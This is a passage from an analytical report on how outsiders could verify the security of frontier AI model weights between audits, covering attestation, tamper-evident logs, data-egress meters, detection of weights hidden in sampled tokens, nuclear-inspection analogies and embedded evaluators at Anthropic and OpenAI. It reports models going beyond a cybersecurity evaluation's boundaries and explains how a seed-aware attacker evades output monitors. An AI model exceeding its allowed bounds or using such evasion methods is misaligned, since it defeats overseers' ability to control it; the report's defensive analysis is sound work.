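Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the loader had a bug that wrote pieces of the weights to an ordinary file, every attestation would still pass. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND therefore wants code for SL4 and SL5 to be specified in advance, audited and signed. Attestation also measures the software loaded at the start, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the running program may leave the measurement unchanged.

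Outsiders have to trust the chip maker as well. Anyone who obtained a chip's private signing key could forge its statements. Nvidia's design is proprietary, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) warns that this makes it hard to judge whether the design would withstand attacks.

Physical access is probably the biggest worry. Cohere, a language model developer, lists the remaining risks of its confidential-computing product in its *Security Model*, including invasive probing of the chip and side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from timing or other traces of a computation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its main memory or the direct links between chips, but the next generation encrypts both. A reader of an attestation therefore needs to know which chip produced it.

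Anthropic left the security of the building, and of the software that separates virtual machines, to its computing providers. That is reasonable if the provider is a large cloud company with no interest in the weights. But if a developer owns the data centre, its own staff have the best physical access to the chips. Cloud companies also promise to limit what their operators can do, but outsiders find such promises hard to check. Amazon had a third party verify its promise, so anyone relying on an attestation may still be relying partly on an old report.

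Better chips would not solve the problem of copies stored elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their paper to running finished models and warn that insecure backups may defeat the protection. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops. If a developer had 1,000 servers that all attested correctly and one laptop with the same file, the servers' attestations would not reveal the laptop's copy.

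For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to keep weights confidential from the start of training, so that even its own staff never have direct access. If that worked, there would be no earlier unencrypted copy to forget about. The approach would also greatly change how researchers work, since many need to open a model and modify it.

### What confidential computing costs, and who uses it

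*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured inference systems lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed, and training lost 10 to 13 per cent. Badly configured systems lost 30 to 40 per cent.

The chips calculate at nearly full speed, and the delay comes from encrypting the data sent between them. Sending one instruction from the main processor to the AI chip took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a simplified test that sent about 181 separate instructions for each step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the instructions once and replayed them as a bundle, each step took only 4 per cent longer.

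Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. If the slowdown they measured in training applied to a $200 million run, the extra computing time might cost roughly $20 million to $30 million. It might not apply, because a frontier model trains on far more than the eight chips in their test, with much more traffic between machines.

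Outside auditors could also use enclaves to test a model without seeing its weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that confidential computing slowed a model with about 744 billion weights by 33 to 38 per cent when the auditor's tools recorded its internal activity. They put the usual slowdown at 5 to 7 per cent. Their company sells the enclaves, but even the larger slowdown seems tolerable for an occasional test.

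It is less clear which developers use confidential computing for frontier weights. *OpenPcc* reports that Google, Anthropic and Apple each have their own enclave-based designs, and finds the assurances of Google's design difficult to verify. In June 2025, Anthropic said it was "still early in this work". *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a probability of about 70 per cent that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027. None of these sources establishes that a frontier developer already keeps every copy of its best model inside enclaves.

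### Logs that reveal deletions

An auditor who visits in March and again in November depends on the company's logs for the months between, and the company could edit those logs before the second visit. A tamper-evident log makes such editing visible. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so if someone deletes an entry from June, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. To hide the deletion, they would have to recompute every later entry.

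The owner of the log can rewrite an old entry and recompute every hash after it, so someone else needs to hold earlier hashes. Suppose the company sends an auditor the latest hash every hour. Each hash is 32 bytes, so this adds up to 768 bytes a day, and the auditor learns nothing about the log's contents. In November, the auditor recomputes the chain and checks that it includes every hash received since March. This check would detect changes to older entries, but the company could still rewrite entries made since the last hash it sent.

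*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests a related structure, a Merkle tree, in which a single hash covers many records. A trusted logging device would sign the hashes with a key that no other machine holds. Other systems would store the hashes they had seen and periodically check that they were still in the log, so an attacker would have to compromise many machines at once to alter the log undetected.

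These methods show only that nobody changed the log after the software wrote it. If the software never recorded an access to the weights, or recorded it wrongly, the chain would preserve the mistake. The methods need very little computation compared with running a model, so a developer could start sending hashes to its auditor long before it had enclaves. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it does this for logs of access to its weights.

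### What a limit on outgoing data can rule out

A limit on outgoing data slows a thief down and gives an outsider an upper bound on how much anyone could have stolen. Anthropic can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is copying weights. When it announced its limits in May 2025, it expected them to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult. Such limits hinder engineers who need to move large files, but they don't slow the model's calculations.

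The upper bound gives less assurance when the gap between audits is long. At 10 gigabytes a day, 2.29 terabytes could leave in the 229 days between 31 March and 15 November, which is more than the whole 2-terabyte model. An auditor could therefore confirm that the limit held every day and still be unable to rule out a theft.

A meter that counts the data that actually left would be more useful. If it showed that only 100 gigabytes had crossed the link since March, a thief could have at most 5 per cent of the uncompressed weights. Even compressed by a factor of 16, the model would take up 125 gigabytes, so the thief would not have all of it. At a factor of 100, the most pessimistic estimate from Brown and colleagues, the model would fit into 20 gigabytes, and the meter reading could not rule out the theft of the whole model.

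An outsider would have to trust that the meter reported accurately and covered every way data could leave, including on a storage device carried out by hand. The method works much better for a storage site or research cluster than for servers that answer customers, because a thief could hide stolen weights in the replies.

### Checking replies for hidden weights

A language model chooses each token partly at random. An attacker who controls the server can make some of those choices deliberately, for example by writing "big" to send a 1 and "large" to send a 0. An accomplice who poses as a customer collects the replies and reassembles the weights. Each reply looks normal, so a filter that searches for strange text won't find anything.

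*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes repeating the computation as a defence. The company logs each prompt and reply along with the seed, the number that determines the random choices. A separate, isolated server then reruns a random selection of the prompts with a trusted copy of the model and compares the resulting tokens with those in the logged replies. If the original server ran the model honestly, the same seed should nearly always produce the same tokens.

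The verifier's output won't always match the original, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. The verifier estimates how likely ordinary rounding is to have caused each mismatch. A switch between two tokens that were almost tied is plausible, but a switch to one that was far behind is suspicious.

On a model with 30 billion weights, this limited an attacker to hiding data in less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. However, 200 days is still shorter than the 229-day gap in the running example.

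Checking a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier can process the whole reply in one pass instead of token by token. The verifier also needs to check only some of the traffic. If 1 per cent of messages carried hidden data, a random sample of about 460 messages would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The attacker must not be able to predict which messages will be checked, or they could hide the data only in the others.

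False alarms are a bigger difficulty than speed. The paper reports a false-positive rate below 1 per cent in its abstract and 0.01 per cent in its body. At about four bytes per token, 1,000 gigabytes a day is 250 billion tokens. Checking 1 per cent of them would wrongly flag about 250,000 tokens a day even at the lower rate, so a security team needs a way to combine the flags before anyone reviews them.

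In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) describe a monitor that keeps a running score, starting at 1. The score rises when replies contain more suspicious mismatches than honest traffic does and can fall when they don't. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. They prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs, if the prompts, model and software stay like those used to calibrate it. A developer that changes its software every week might have to recalibrate often.

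In tests on four models, the monitor caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies. The 2025 rule missed all of these attacks and raised an alarm on every comparable stream of honest replies. This comparison is a little unfair to the earlier work, which let the company using it decide how to combine flags. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had to pick a method, and they raised the alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous.

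Attackers who know the seed are much harder to catch, because they can choose to hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied. On one model, the monitor detected none of these attacks within 250 replies when they leaked up to 0.03 bits per token. At that top rate, an attacker who controlled all the traffic in the example above would leak just under 1 gigabyte a day. Leaking a 2-terabyte model would take almost six years, or about four months if the attacker compressed it by a factor of 16.

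A small secret, however, such as a 256-bit encryption key, would fit into about 8,400 tokens at that rate, or roughly 6,300 words. Someone who had already stolen an encrypted backup would need only the key to decrypt it. Keeping the key in hardware that the reply-writing software can't read is therefore important, and output checks can't substitute for that.

Anyone relying on these checks has to trust the verification server and the completeness of its logs. The server also needs its own copy of the weights, which must be protected too. The server could run inside an enclave and send out only its verdicts, so that an outside auditor could verify its software without receiving the model. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, but the experiments used openly available models and don't show whether Anthropic checks its own traffic this way.

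In principle, a zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify, without seeing the weights or rerunning the model, that a particular model produced an output. But MIRI's 2025 paper *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that generating the proof slows a model by several orders of magnitude. At 100 seconds per token, near the low end of the paper's figures for older models, a 1,000-token reply would take more than a day.

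### How nuclear inspectors cover the time between visits

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with gaps between inspections for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that it safeguards more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and that about 275 inspectors regularly make visits. Because inspectors can't always be at every site, they try to maintain "continuity of knowledge", meaning confidence that what they established on the last visit is still true.

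The simplest tool is a seal. An inspector measures the material in a container, then closes it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement is still valid. Inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. Cameras cover places that operators need to keep open. An earlier count from the American Nuclear Society lists 1,563 cameras and 137 facilities under remote monitoring. The US Department of Energy (2021) lists seals and surveillance alongside on-site inspections and material accounting, so they supplement visits rather than replace them.

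Seals and cameras could also help with AI chips, because they cover the weakness of attestation. A chip can sign a statement about its software, but the statement may not reveal that someone has attached a probe to the chip. A seal on the server cabinet, with a camera pointed at it, would help show whether anyone had opened the cabinet since the auditor left. An outside body would have to own the seals and receive the pictures, because otherwise the company could replace both.

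The IAEA's approach to inspection intervals is the more interesting idea to borrow. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, which is roughly how long it would take to turn the material into weapon parts. These estimates inform goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, which in turn help set how often they visit. Material that is nearly ready for a bomb is inspected more often than material that needs a lot of work. FDD (2017) describes a matching goal for quantity, which concerns whether a significant amount has gone missing.

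For weights, the closest equivalent is the time needed to copy them out. Over a fast connection, copying takes 27 minutes, and no inspector could visit that often. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day on outgoing data and compression by a factor of 16, it takes 12.5 days, so a weekly check of the meter would usually come before the thief had finished. On this reasoning, a yearly audit would make sense only if the limit were low enough to make copying take more than a year.

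### Why a theft of weights leaves nothing missing

Nuclear material accounting can detect theft because removing material leaves less of it behind. An inspector can compare what came in, what went out and what remains, and investigate a shortfall. Copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, with the same size and hash, so an inspector could verify the main store every day for a year without detecting that copies had been taken. To detect theft of weights, inspectors have to monitor the routes by which copies could leave.

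The timing also differs, because someone who diverts nuclear material still has to convert it, which gives governments time to respond. Stolen weights need no conversion, so a thief with suitable chips and knowledge of the architecture could run the model the same day. Any delay that allows time for a response therefore has to come before the last of the weights leave the building.

Inspectors also have a better chance of finding an undeclared nuclear site than a hidden copy of model weights, because handling nuclear material can leave traces that environmental samples pick up. A copy of the weights on a drive in a drawer leaves no such traces. If nobody recorded the copying when it happened, later inspections of the company's declared systems are unlikely to reveal it.

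## Outside evaluators and testers inside AI companies

Someone who works inside an AI company might hear about a copy of the weights on a drive in a drawer, which an annual inspector would probably miss. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company for weeks or longer with access to its internal systems. The companies were mainly responding to worries about how their models behave. Whether these evaluators could also help provide assurance about weight security between audits depends on what they may examine, how long they stay and what they may publish.

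### Anthropic's agreements with Faculty and METR

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. The work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carried a Reuters report. Anthropic pays for this work directly.

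Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

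METR will publish its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto the findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic plans to give other evaluators less access. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

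Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. METR could probably afford this, since its *Updates* reported that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company, partly to meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. The table summarises the terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length.

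| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
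| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no public results about internal-only models; a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the task, OpenAI gives these assessors access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and some of its researchers and engineers. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may talk to.

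If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the list, that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

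Apollo's publication rules affect whether outsiders would learn about a lapse. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. What employees say in conversation is harder to publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was off for a week in January, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing.

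### Whether any of this covers weights

None of the published remits commits an evaluator to testing how well a company protects its weights. OpenAI's four assessments cover alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is roughly what an Illinois auditor will have to check from 2028.

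METR's remit at Anthropic is broader, because it includes incidents and practices. METR could presumably write about a broken access control on the weight files if it came across one. But nothing obliges it to look for one, and its October and November reviews of Anthropic's August risk report dealt with misalignment and risks from automated research.

An earlier exercise came closer. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems to find faults. An evaluator learns something from such a test about the risk that AI agents inside the company could steal the weights, but little about the risk of theft through a stolen password or a bribed administrator.

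OpenAI's assessors may nevertheless work close to the weights. METR's access includes sampling from checkpoints, which means running saved copies of the model and collecting the output. Sampling doesn't require the ability to copy the checkpoint files, and whether the assessors could copy them depends on how OpenAI set up their accounts.

### Three weeks at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried out an embedded evaluation at OpenAI before the November agreements. Each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found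 several weaknesses in the monitoring system.

The two organisations assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. They announced their findings on 22 October, 93 days after that date. By then, OpenAI had told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Someone who read the announcement that day therefore learned about a system that had since changed, and had to rely on OpenAI's word for its current state. QuesTek's customers were in much the same position with a SOC 2 report signed 103 days after the audited period. The public evidence was not much more recent even though the testers worked inside the company.

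OpenAI received a 61-page report from the exercise, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, although they expected more transparency in future. An exercise like this can considerably improve a company's security while giving outsiders little assurance.

### What evaluators gain by staying

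Evaluators would catch few lapses just by being on site for a few weeks. If a control fails on one random night of the year, evaluators who are there for 22 days have a 6 per cent chance of being present when it happens. An auditor who samples 25 days has about the same chance of including that night. If the control is off for a week, the evaluators' chance rises only to about 8 per cent, because their days are consecutive, while the auditor's rises to 39 per cent. A team that stays for four months, as Apollo's will, would be present for about a third of one-night lapses.

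Evaluators working inside a company can read old logs, as an auditor would, but because they stay longer, they may also hear about a change while it is still being planned. If engineers are preparing to move a model to a new cluster, an evaluator can ask who will be able to read the weights there and look at the settings on the day the cluster opens. An annual auditor might first see the cluster months later, or never see it if management has left it outside the system boundary.

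Evaluators also learn from people who don't think they have anything important to report. Von Arx said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." An outsider who had heard in May that models at OpenAI had unintended internet access might have asked what else the models' machines could reach, or might have missed its significance, as OpenAI's leaders did. But an outsider who had no access to Slack and could speak only to approved contacts might never have heard about it.

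For weight security, the most useful advantage of a resident evaluator is probably being able to repeat a test. After a company says it has fixed a fault, the evaluator can try the same attack again the following week. They can also check whether a meter on outgoing data covers every route out of the building, by tracing the cables and asking what happens to old drives.

These advantages last only as long as the placement. If Transluce leaves after six weeks and publishes two months later, its readers have a gap period, as readers of an audit report do. To cover the months between audits, a company would need evaluators there all the time, or at least at short, irregular intervals. Very long placements are also risky because evaluators may become friendly with the people they assess. Rotating the evaluators would help, although each newcomer would have to learn the systems.

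### Attacks that the security team does not expect

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a company's systems. In an unannounced test, the people who guard the systems aren't told the dates, though a few executives are. RAND's measures for SL4 and the strictest scheme from Mitch and colleagues both include practice attacks of some kind.

For weights, such a test could use a dummy file of random numbers, as large as the real weights and kept in the same storage under the same protections. Testers would try to copy it out. If they succeeded, the company would learn which route they had used, how long they had needed and how long it took anyone to notice, without any real weights leaving. An auditor who examines controls one at a time can't easily measure either of those durations.

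Testers should arrive unannounced because companies can prepare for an audit they expect, as some card companies do. Suppose an AI company lets an important control lapse for half the year and restores it before the auditor comes. If testers visit at three random times during the year, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one visit happens during the lapse, though the testers would still have to find the weakness.

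A break-in is much more informative than a failure to break in. Testers with a one-in-five chance of breaking in during each quarterly test would still fail all four times in a year about 41 per cent of the time. They also work under restrictions that a real thief can ignore, so they can't extort an engineer or spend years planting someone on the staff. A handful of testers working for a few weeks also have far fewer resources than the attacker in the SL5 draft, who has 1,000 experts and $1 billion. Anyone who publishes a good result should therefore say which class of attacker the testers were imitating and when the test took place.

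Tests can also cause the kind of incident they are meant to prevent. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went beyond a cybersecurity evaluation's intended boundaries. The partners were measuring what the models could do, not testing OpenAI's defences, but a penetration tester who ran an AI agent near a live weight store would be taking a similar risk. That is a good reason to start with the dummy file and a person who can stop the test.

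### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic's announcement that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests.

The amount of material is a problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July to look for incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. At five minutes per run, six people working 40 hours a week would need about 49 weeks to read them all. Evaluators can give some of the reading to AI agents, as the outside researchers did when they had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

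Six people could cover weight security more thoroughly than they could cover everything a frontier lab does. They could concentrate on the inventory of copies, the list of people and agents with access, and the routes by which large files can leave. This only works if the inventory is right, and finding a forgotten copy on a research cluster could take a lot of their time.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The precedent shows that inspectors can work in a company full of confidential information without halting its business. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades.

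METR also has less authority than a bank examiner. A regulator decides to put its inspectors in a bank, whereas Anthropic invited METR. If METR found that too many people could read the weights, it could publish the finding but could not order Anthropic to restrict access. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would be closer to bank examiners because they would report to the Commerce Department, although the developer would still hire them.

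Hiring many more evaluators may be difficult in the short term. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. More funding alone won't solve this quickly, because few people understand both frontier models and state-level hacking, and AI companies also want to hire them.

### When the company chooses its evaluators

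The Gujarat experiment gives reason to worry when a company selects and pays its own inspectors. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A large consultancy could hesitate to embarrass a business partner even if it does not depend on any one client. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

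A nonprofit that funds its own work avoids that conflict, but the company still controls access, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval is a good safeguard against this. Its right to contest redactions is probably as important, because readers can then see where the company and the evaluator disagree.

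Employees also have to be willing to talk to evaluators. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dispute may make engineers hesitate to tell an evaluator about a lapse. A written rule protecting such conversations would help more than general encouragement.

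OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is reasonable for weight security, as it is for a downgraded certificate, provided that a regulator is told immediately. The evaluator could later publish when the problem was discovered and when someone outside the company confirmed the fix.

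### Leaks to rivals and new routes to the weights

AI companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, which is understandable because METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher could cause harm without stealing a file, simply by remembering an architecture or a training method. Anthropic's decision to withhold its model architecture from METR reduces this risk. It also prevents a thief who compromises METR from getting the architecture there, which would help them run stolen weights.

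METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's own precautions. Only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to it by an animal codename even among themselves. Access to most of METR's services requires an approved device, and software monitors the logs for signs of compromised accounts. METR tests and audits its own security at least once a year. METR had two security incidents in 2026 despite these measures.

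An evaluator's account could also give an attacker a new way to reach the weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined such risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its seven categories of risk include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists. Access would persist if, for example, an evaluator's login still worked after the evaluation ended, like the former employees' accounts that QuesTek's auditor found.

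The risk that six evaluators add depends on what they can access. Suppose 100 employees can read the weights, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of having their account stolen. The chance that at least one account is stolen in a year is about 9.5 per cent, and giving six evaluators the same access raises it to about 10.1 per cent. The increase would be larger if evaluators were more attractive targets than ordinary staff, which is plausible for people who work with several AI companies. If the evaluators can't read the weights, they don't add this particular risk.

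People who check weight security rarely need the weights themselves. They need the access lists, logs, network settings and perhaps a dummy file to try to steal. Hurel and colleagues recommend matching controls to the kind of access each evaluation requires, based on familiar principles such as granting only the access needed and ending it on a fixed date. They also assign responsibility for each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. OpenAI followed similar principles in its pilot by keeping the evaluators' devices on the premises.

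Logs and access lists are also sensitive. A company could let evaluators read them only on its own machines and record what they open. It could also have a second outsider check that the company has not used security as an excuse to hide a lapse.
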